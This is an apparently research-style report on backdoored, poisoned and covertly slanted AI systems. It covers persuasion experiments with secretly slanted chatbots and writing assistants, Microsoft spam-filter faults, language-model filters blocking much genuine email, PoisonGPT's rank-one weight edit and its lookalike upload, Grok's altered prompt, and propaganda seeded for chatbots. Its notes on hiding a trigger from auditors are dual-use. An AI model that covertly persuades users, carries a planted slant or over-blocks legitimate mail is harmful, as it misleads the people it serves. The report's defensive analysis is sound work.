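In some experiments, researchers hid the AI's slant from participants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that they were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were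 also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same view.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this to subjects such as the death penalty, with 2,582 people. Those who saw the slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale afterward, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward its position. About three-quarters of those who had help from the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

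The same suggestions had less effect when shown as static text, so part of the influence came from the act of writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the assistant's. A backdoor that slants a writing tool's suggestions could therefore influence users more than one that adds the same slant to a chatbot's answers.

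Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested something closer to a single answer. They showed 2,004 people mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a disputed practice. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's position, and attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page.

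A slanted model may sway people even when they notice the slant. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans used a model without knowing that it might have a liberal or conservative bias. Their opinions and decisions shifted even when the bias went against their own party, and people who recognised the bias shifted no less than those who did not.

### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

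In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure people saw the slanted text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

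For the next eight weeks, part of the group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The rest used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

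The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The covert arguments changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

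The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention.

This explains only part of the difference. Having the slanted chatbot raised the share of people who met an argument for its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the arguments reached:

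$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07\ \text{standard deviations}$$

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with the sentences that named basic income typically totaling 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such arguments saw more than twice as many as people with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no further.

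Users of the slanted chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher than the other group rated theirs, on a five-point scale of how much it tried to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but during the eight weeks they trusted and used it about as much as the other group did theirs.

### What would be different with a backdoor

A backdoor triggered by a topic acts when the user has already raised that topic, so the whole answer can be slanted. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this situation than their main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is probably the best available estimate for a slanted answer to a direct question, although the participants had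 not chosen the subject.

People who ask about politics unprompted may be harder to persuade because, as Velez and colleagues point out, they are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are difficult to change. The slant may also be weaker than in these experiments. Das and colleagues' poisoned models became more negative on average, but a negative tone is not the same as an informative, persuasive argument. In Graf and colleagues' study, training on clean conversations removed most of a model's preference for one company.

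The researchers who ran the field experiment argue that a company would risk losing customers by using its chatbot for covert persuasion. That risk may deter the company, but not an outsider who has poisoned its model. The researchers also suggest that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. Auditors would catch a backdoor this way only if their questions contained the trigger, which is less likely when the trigger is a local candidate than when it is a major political subject.

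### Trust, warnings and corrections

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested whether readers discount a misleading article when told that an AI wrote it. They told some readers that ChatGPT had written an article in favour of tax cuts for the rich, and others that a man named Alex Kennedy had. The article influenced both groups' reasoning, with no significant difference between them. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025), 1,601 people in Spain and the UK rated fake news items. Whether ChatGPT or a person had written an item made no significant difference to their trust in it.

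An AI can influence how people judge a text it did not write. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025, *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*) found that credibility scores from an AI affected how people judged political news more than likes and shares did.

None of these experiments compared the effect of the same false claim when it came from an assistant the reader uses every day, a news organisation or an unknown account. Showing readers an article with a ChatGPT byline is a poor substitute for testing an assistant they know. Trust may matter, since the covert arguments in the field experiment moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

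Experiments on warnings have had conflicting results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or others can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model that argued about politics. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, without significantly reducing general trust in AI.

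In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced its influence by 28%. ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions, so the warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. Warning readers about a backdoored model may also make them reject sound answers.

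Warnings did not help in the experiments on articles and writing assistants. Spearing and colleagues found no significant benefit from ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, or from a longer explanation of why AI text can be false. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not protect them either. This may be because people have less chance to object when they read an article or accept a suggestion mid-sentence than when they talk with a model. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read their strongest warning argued more with the model.

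Nobody can show a warning just before a backdoored answer unless they already know about the backdoor. Otherwise, the warning would have to appear all the time, and users might soon stop reading it.

Corrections looked more promising. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues reduced the article's influence by refuting its claims afterwards, but they removed it completely only when they combined the refutation with the earlier explanation. A deployer who discovered a backdoor could use their logs to find the people who had received false answers and send them corrections. That would be much harder if the answers had appeared on a public account, because the deployer may not know who read them.

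### How many people would change their minds?

Some doubt that slanted AI replies would change many votes. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon writes that we are nowhere near a future in which persuasive AI or sophisticated disinformation skews elections, and he worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Earlier research on campaigns supports this caution. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A slanted reply also has to reach people to change their votes, and many prefer to avoid politics.

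A rough calculation shows how much depends on the topic. Suppose that a backdoored chatbot has a million users, each of whom has 80 conversations in eight weeks, and that half of its answers on the trigger topic are slanted. Suppose also that every slanted answer reaches a different person. The number of people who change their answer to a yes-or-no question is then

$$1{,}000{,}000\times 80\times p\times 0.5\times e$$

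where $p$ is the share of conversations about the topic and $e$ is the share of readers who change their answer. For a low value of $e$, the example uses 2%, which is the 1-point effect of the covert arguments divided by the 51% of people they reached. The high value is 21%, from the open conversation. Velez and colleagues give the values of $p$: the first two come from their own platform, and the third from Anthropic's count of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026.

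| Trigger topic | Share of conversations | Slanted answers | People who change their answer, low estimate | People who change their answer, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | 16,000 | 320 | 3,360 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 120,000 | 2,400 | 25,200 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 204,000 | 4,080 | 42,840 |

The effects come from a question about basic income, on which few Americans have firm views, so both estimates are probably too high for abortion or a presidential candidate. The high estimate also assumes that one answer persuades people as much as a whole conversation. Some people would ask about the same topic many times, which would reduce the number of readers further. The low estimate could be zero, because the 1-point effect behind it could be due to chance.

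Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, answers such doubts by saying that small effects can decide an election. He told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough. To sway that many with a backdoor triggered by the topic of elections, an attacker would need about 4.9 million users in the state on the low estimate and about 470,000 on the high one. A backdoor in one of the most popular chatbots might reach that many people, but one in a small company's support assistant would not.

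Velez and colleagues also accept that even their small effect could matter in a close race, and they expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives. Chatbot replies on public accounts could extend that reach much faster, but the experiments in this section don't measure how much people's views change when they scroll past a stranger's exchange with a chatbot.

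The sceptics' argument also concerns elections, where a few changed minds rarely affect the result. A false answer about a medicine could cause injury even if it misleads only one patient. Dong and colleagues showed that an adapter can make a medical chatbot recommend a chosen drug. However, the experiments on readers mostly measured political opinions, and none tested whether patients would follow such a recommendation.

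## Genuine email lost by filters in use

Email filters also lose genuine email when nobody is attacking them. Microsoft's filters did so in at least four incidents between April 2025 and November 2026, and Microsoft blamed each one on its own model or rules. None of them was a backdoor, but they show how long a large filter can turn away one kind of email before its operator corrects it, and which losses the operator can undo.

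### Adobe links and Gmail accounts

Exchange Online, the Microsoft 365 service that many organisations use for email, marked some genuine emails as spam from 09:04 UTC on 22 April 2025 until 11:04 UTC on 24 April, particularly those with links to Adobe's website. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a machine learning model had misclassified the emails "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". An ordinary error like this can look like a backdoor. Microsoft corrected it by running a process called Replay Time Travel on the links, whose name suggests that it re-examined email the filter had already handled.

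The false alarm also exposed confidential files. ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files and links, received a surge of Adobe links from Defender XDR, a Microsoft security product that had wrongly flagged them as malicious. According to ANY.RUN, its users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN then made those analyses private.

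On 25 April, the day after the Adobe fault ended, customers noticed that Exchange Online was quarantining email from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that the cause was again a machine learning model. Administrators could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through while they waited for a fix. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a log of Microsoft's notices, still listed the problem on the morning of 1 May. That day, Microsoft announced that it had restored an earlier version of the model. This stopped new errors but would not by itself have released the email already in quarantine.

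The fault was also inconsistent. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a post on Microsoft's forum, a customer describes an email to two people that reached one and was quarantined for the other. A reply identifies the problem as incident EX1064599.

### Two faulty rules

From 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026 to 14:00 UTC on 12 February, Exchange Online quarantined genuine email as phishing. According to Microsoft's final notice on the incident, *EX1227432* (2026), the cause was an updated rule about links, which was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Microsoft described those affected only as "some users" sending or receiving email.

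While the fault was still unresolved, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* that engineers were releasing messages from quarantine but had given no date for finishing. They released the last ones a week after the fault began, so an email from the first day could have arrived seven days late, too late for many appointments and deadlines.

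In November 2026, Microsoft's free email services rejected genuine messages. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, quotes Microsoft's notice EX1545193, which attributes the rejections to an update to the spam enforcement rules. Microsoft dated the fault from 18:00 UK time on 6 November to 11:02 on 9 November, although the email security firm MailRoute had logged refusals on 5 November. Microsoft reversed the update, but senders had to find and resend the messages its servers had already refused.

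Most of the refused senders used domains without a DMARC record, a public entry that specifies how other email services should check messages sent in the domain's name. During the fault, the testing firm DMARKOFF sent a message from a domain without this record to 16 Outlook.com and Hotmail mailboxes, and all 16 refused it. All 16 accepted the same message when the domain had the most basic record.

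DMARKOFF's test works like the insertion tests for backdoors. The testers found the feature that mattered without access to Microsoft's rules, but they had a clue because the error message mentioned DMARC. They would have no such clue when testing a filter with a backdoor triggered by a firm's name.

The fault also affected people who had no reason to expect it. According to Microsoft's *Announcements*, the company requires these authentication records from domains that send over 5,000 emails a day, but Heaton writes that in November even a one-line reply from a small office could bounce.

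### What happens to an email after a filter flags it

A backdoor in a filter controls only how the filter classifies an email. The deployer's settings determine what happens to the email next, and therefore how much harm a wrong classification does.

| Outcome | What the recipient can do | What the sender learns | Who can restore the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk folder | Find it by looking | Usually nothing | The recipient |
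| Quarantine | Release it or ask an administrator, depending on the settings | Usually nothing | The recipient, an administrator or the provider |
| Rejection with notice | Nothing, unless the sender gets in touch another way | That delivery failed, with an error code | Only the sender, by sending it again |
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing | Only the sender, who doesn't know there is a problem |

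Rejection informs the sender, the one person who can fix the problem, although it looks harsher than quarantine. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* advised people who had been expecting a message in November to contact the sender, since searching the spam folder would not help. However, the rejection notices were not always useful. Heaton describes them as full of acronyms and easy to mistake for a glitch. The notices listed three kinds of authentication as missing from the message, but MailRoute found that most of the rejected domains had at least one of the three working.

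Quarantine keeps a copy, which is why Microsoft could eventually deliver the February email. During that week, though, most senders would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Silent deletion leaves no copy to release and also produces no notice. An attacker who had backdoored a filter would probably do the most damage at an organisation that silently deleted suspected phishing.

The harm from genuine email being sent to junk folders depends on how often people check them. In February 2018, while investigating a fault that did this, the University of Pennsylvania's computing department, Penn ISC, advised users to check their junk folders regularly until Microsoft had solved the problem. Suppose a patient checks once every 30 days and a clinic's email arrives seven days before an appointment. If the email is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, the patient has a 23%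 chance (7/30) of finding it in time. A patient who checks every week would always find it before the appointment.

### How often language models block genuine email

Microsoft's notices don't state what share of genuine email its filters lose, either normally or during a fault. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured the share that language models block. The study tested 11 models as email agents that decide without human help whether to follow the links in a message or block it. The test set contained 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 genuine ones, all written by a language model, and Litvak ran every model with ten different system prompts. The table gives averages over the 11 models for four of those prompts.

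| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Genuine emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

An office would soon stop using a filter with these false positive rates. Over six general prompts, including these four, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 9.8% of genuine email, while Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 81.2%.

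Litvak got much better results by telling the models to check whether the links in an email led to the sender's own domain. With this kind of prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the genuine ones. At that rate, the organisation in the earlier example, which receives 10,000 genuine emails a day, would still lose about 380 of them.

To account for the cost of false positives, Litvak combines the two rates in a score called Safetility:

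$$S=\frac{R^2}{1+(F/0.10)^5}$$

Here $R$ is the share of phishing the agent blocks, and $F$ is the share of genuine email it blocks. The fifth power makes the score drop sharply once $F$ passes 10%. For an agent that blocks 90% of phishing, raising $F$ from 5% to 20% lowers the score from 79% to 2.5%.

A narrow failure barely changes the score, although broad failures lower it sharply. GPT-4o-mini's rates give it a score of 87.1%. If a backdoor made it block nearly everything from one firm, and this raised $F$ from 3.8% to 4.0%, the score would fall only to 86.9%. The firm would have lost almost all its email to the customer using the filter, but a buyer comparing products would not notice the difference.

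In Litvak's tests, two language models blocked most genuine emails that linked to domains other than the sender's, with no attacker involved. Links matched the sender's domain in 98.4% of the genuine test emails, but much real email links elsewhere, such as to a shared document or an online meeting. When Litvak tested 100 genuine emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%, although Grok 4.1 had blocked only 1.1% of genuine email in the main test. A filter with an excellent overall score could therefore block most of a clinic's emails if they linked to an outside booking site.

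False positive rates in real use could differ for other reasons too. The genuine test emails contained no urgent language or requests to verify anything, so they were probably easier to recognise than a bank's real security alert. But a commercial filter can use evidence that these agents lacked, such as a sender's past behaviour.

Other published scores don't give enough information to calculate a false positive rate. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to separate spam from genuine email, using corporate email from Enron, the more varied SpamAssassin collection and a set of recent phishing emails. After training on all three datasets, Google's Gemma 2 classified 91.3% of unseen emails correctly, but Llama 3.1 classified only 68.2% correctly.

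Those errors include missed spam and blocked genuine email. If half the test emails were genuine, Gemma's accuracy and its average precision of 92.0% (how often its labels were right) would be consistent with blocking either about 2% or about 15% of genuine email. Bobe and colleagues describe missed spam as the model's main failure, so the lower figure seems more likely.

The failures examined arose because Gemma had learned to treat formal, corporate writing as genuine and other styles as spam. It therefore accepted spam that looked like a professional newsletter. The same bias could presumably make it reject genuine email from people who write informally, even though nobody had planted a trigger.

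Errors in the test data make any such rate less certain. Gemma confidently assigned a different label to about 17% of the emails in the Enron collection, which Nelson and colleagues and Kurita and colleagues also used in their attacks on filters. When Bobe and colleagues read some of the emails where Gemma's labels differed from the datasets' labels, they found obvious scams labelled as genuine. Blocking such a scam is correct but counts as a false positive. Some of the other emails may be genuine ones that Gemma would have blocked, and only a human reader could tell these from the mislabelled scams.

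### Campaign email in the 2020 US election

A filter can also treat groups of senders very differently without anyone intending it. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues signed up for candidates' emails with just over 100 Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts and collected more than 300,000 emails over five months. Gmail marked about 68% of the emails from Republican candidates as spam, compared with 8% of those from Democrats. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of emails from Democrats than from Republicans as spam, by about 20 and 14 percentage points respectively.

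These gaps could have arisen without anyone at the three companies favouring a party, because campaigns differ in how they send email and in how many recipients report it as spam, and a filter can learn from both. The researchers said they had no reason to believe that the companies had created the gaps deliberately. The accounts were also artificial, and Gmail's gap narrowed when the researchers moved messages out of the spam folder, as an interested supporter might.

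The study used more than 100 accounts over five months to measure differences that affected a large share of campaign email. An investigator looking for a backdoor that targets a single local candidate's email would have far fewer messages to compare.

### Why a narrow failure can last

Penn ISC began receiving reports of the junk folder problem on 1 February 2018 and passed them to Microsoft the next day, but it still could not work out why the fault affected only some users. In March, Penn ISC (2018) investigated reports of a significant increase in false positives. At first, it again found no pattern and did not know how widespread the problem was.

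These failures drew enough complaints to attract attention. Suppose that one lost email in 100 leads to a complaint. A fault that loses 100,000 emails in a day then produces about 1,000 complaints, while a backdoor that loses 19 a day, all about one firm, produces about one every five days. If complaints are independent, the chance of receiving none in the first week is 26% ($0.99^{133}$). A help desk that received one would probably treat the loss as an ordinary mistake and release the email.

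The firm can notice the pattern more easily, because nearly everything it sends to that customer disappears. But if the filter quarantines the mail, the firm sees only that the customer has stopped replying, and may conclude that the customer has lost interest. Adobe and Gmail have so many users that people in different organisations could tell each other about the problem, but a small supplier's few contacts at one company may never realise that they share it.

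Microsoft could also link at least three of its four faults to a recent change in a model or rule. If a backdoor arrived in an update, an organisation that noticed the problem could remove it by going back to the previous version. If the backdoor had been in the model since it was first installed, the organisation would see no sudden rise in lost email to prompt an investigation and would have no earlier version to restore.

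## Reply systems in use that were altered or fed false material

Microsoft's faults were accidents. In the best-known cases of chatbots giving out false or slanted material, someone interfered deliberately, but rarely changed the model's weights. One company edited a model as a demonstration. Someone at xAI changed a chatbot's instructions. Propagandists and pranksters have published false web pages for chatbots to find. None of these people hid a backdoor in a model to deceive the public, and the methods they used instead are relevant to whether a propagandist would want one.

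### A model with one false fact

In 2023, the company Mithril Security released a language model that answered most questions normally but named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they made it from GPT-J-6B, a free model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by altering the weights directly, instead of training the model on poisoned examples.

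"Rank one" describes the size of the change. The method adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of one column of numbers, $u$, and one row, $v^{\top}$:

$$W'=W+u\,v^{\top}$$

For an input vector $x$, the edit changes the matrix's output by $u\,(v^{\top}x)$. The method chooses $v$ so that $v^{\top}x$ is large when $x$ represents the subject of the fact, here the first man on the moon, and close to zero for most other subjects. For that subject, the added multiple of $u$ moves the output towards the new answer.

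PoisonGPT comes close to being a backdoored reply generator, because a question about the first moon landing works as the trigger. But the trigger is the very question it answers falsely, so anyone who asks it, including a tester, gets the false answer. An attacker with a backdoor could have the model answer that question correctly for most people and give the false answer only when the text also contained a certain name or phrase.

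Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, because the two models' accuracy on a test called ToxiGen differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so a false fact about the moon was unlikely to affect the score. A history quiz with the right question would have exposed the model. Their result supports the narrower point that a good score on one test is not evidence about subjects the test leaves out.

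Mithril Security uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public repository of models, under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Mithril Security revealed the deception itself in a blog post that also advertised its product for proving where a model came from.

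Neither account records anyone who was misled. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that the model was unlikely to be used in a real product. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the group's real name, so the trick depended on someone mistyping the name. Hugging Face said its procedures already limited the reach of such an upload, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

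Criminals have also put harmful models on Hugging Face, but for a different purpose. The security company Synacktiv warns of downloaded models that wait for a trigger and then spread disinformation, and says this is not far-fetched because researchers have found malicious models on the site. In its example, however, the attacker had hidden a program in the model's file that could give him access to the computer of anyone who loaded it. Security specialists also call this a backdoor, but it is unrelated to what the model writes. The example shows that people will load a stranger's file, which an attacker with a backdoored model would also need them to do.

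### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users mention it under a post. On 14 May 2025, it began to answer unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted and that the South African government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reports that the questions were about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

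xAI's statement, which VentureBeat prints in full, dates the cause to about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok account's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The model's weights had not changed. xAI did not name the person, publish the wording of the change or explain how it got past the company's review.

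The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with first documenting the behaviour, on the day it began. Several of Grok's replies stated that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real. A chatbot's account of itself is generally poor evidence, but in this case its input did contain an instruction it could repeat. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies went on for several hours. By Thursday they had largely stopped, and the existing ones had been removed from X.

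The instruction seems to have had no working trigger, which is why so many people noticed it. Golbeck suspected that someone had written in a fixed response and mistakenly made it come up much more often than intended. If she is right, the intended version would have looked more like a backdoor, giving a slanted answer only to people who asked about South Africa. They would have received a fluent, on-topic reply, and a reporter reading Grok's other replies would have seen nothing odd.

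An incident three months earlier, in February 2025, came closer to that. Users found that an update to Grok's prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The instruction affected only one kind of question, and it made Grok leave something out rather than add an irrelevant speech, as the later one did. Platformer reports that xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. In both incidents, xAI could fix the chatbot by editing its prompt. With a backdoor in the weights, it would have had to work out that the prompt was not to blame, then retrain the model or go back to an earlier one.

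Newsday and VentureBeat describe confused users but no specific harm, and nobody seems to have measured whether the replies changed any reader's mind. The replies reached people who had come to Grok for an answer. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot to make sense of conversations on X, draws on 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies in many languages.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. The first two measures would not reveal a backdoor, because its instructions are not in the prompt. The third might reveal one if the staff happened to see enough answers on the trigger topic.

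### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published some 3.6 million articles that year. Because few people seem to read the sites, some researchers concluded that the articles were written for language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

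The articles could affect a chatbot in two ways. A developer may include them in training data, which changes the model's weights, or the chatbot may find them in a web search and use them for a single answer. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce the same false answer. A web search leaves the model unaltered, and the false claim disappears from the chatbot's answers once the search stops returning the articles.

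Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). Their figure is the most widely quoted. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

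Researchers repeated part of the test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, and got a very different result. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions about the network's claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

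They accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own explanation is the "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search turns up whatever exists. The links fit this explanation:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a link to a Pravda site |
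|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The overall figure of 8% therefore depends on the choice of questions. An audit using only the first type would have found no links, and one using only the third would have found a rate of 13%.

The researchers treat data voids as evidence against grooming because successful grooming would affect all kinds of questions. This doesn't follow, because a propagandist who invents a story about an unknown laboratory both creates the void and fills it, and he has the best chance with an obscure subject. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create voids artificially. They argue more convincingly, on practical grounds, that a person must ask a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards must then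 fail. They also note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a good reason to discount Dougan's boast.

### Why the audits disagree

Later audits give different figures, mainly because they tested different things. The research organisation ISD looked for any Russian state-attributed content in answers to 300 queries in five languages. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos tested claims from a single Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage.

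In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report the largest test of whether chatbots agree with propaganda. Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) counts the sources that four AI assistants cited when asked about Latvia's 2026 election.

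| Audit | What the questions were about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | False claims from the Pravda network | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| ISD | Neutral and slanted queries | Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one propaganda group | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
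| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeating contested or false claims | 70% and 71% (two models) |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The figure of under 10% is the most useful for someone who asks about a well-known Kremlin narrative, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. GDI's 70% figure applies to subjects few people ask about, but it shows how badly a chatbot can do when the only available sources are false. The Latvian figures don't mean that a third of the Russian answers were false, because a chatbot can cite a source without presenting its claims as true.

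The Latvian result resembles a backdoor in one respect, because people who wrote in Russian got different sources from those who wrote in Latvian. But nobody had to train the models to do this. The share of hostile sources didn't rise as the election approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the difference came mainly from how the assistants search. Poor coverage of a subject likewise leads to false answers without a planted trigger, and a few good newspaper articles could stop this.

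These audits record chatbots' replies to researchers, so they don't document harm to readers. They do show that the problem has lasted. Greene and Shapiro released a first version of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* in May 2026, more than two years after Viginum exposed the network. They still found some citations of Pravda sites, although the models cited reliable news far more often.

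### State media in training data

There is better evidence that propaganda can reach a model's weights when a government controls much of the text available in a language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million (1.64%) of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

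They then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This training was concentrated and applied to a finished model, whereas in ordinary pre-training the same documents would be a tiny part of the data. But commercial models show the same tendency. Nine people compared these models' answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, asked in different languages, without knowing which language each answer had come from. In 75.3% of comparisons, they rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable.

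The favourable lean in the models' answers required no hidden trigger, or even an intention to influence a model, because Chinese state media write for human readers. Unlike a planted falsehood, a favourable answer can also be accurate. The comparison of commercial models can't prove what caused the lean, but the experiment with Llama 2 makes the training data a likely explanation.

Some developers now remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Its developers believe they were the first to filter training data this way. The filtering protects the model's weights, but a chatbot built on the model and connected to a search engine can still fetch the same pages.

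### People who poison models as a protest

In 2026, opponents of AI began organising to publish false text. The Reddit group r/poisonAI started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd stories written as news, hoping that models will learn them. Their best-known success came when Search Assist, which writes answers for the search engine DuckDuckGo, produced the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

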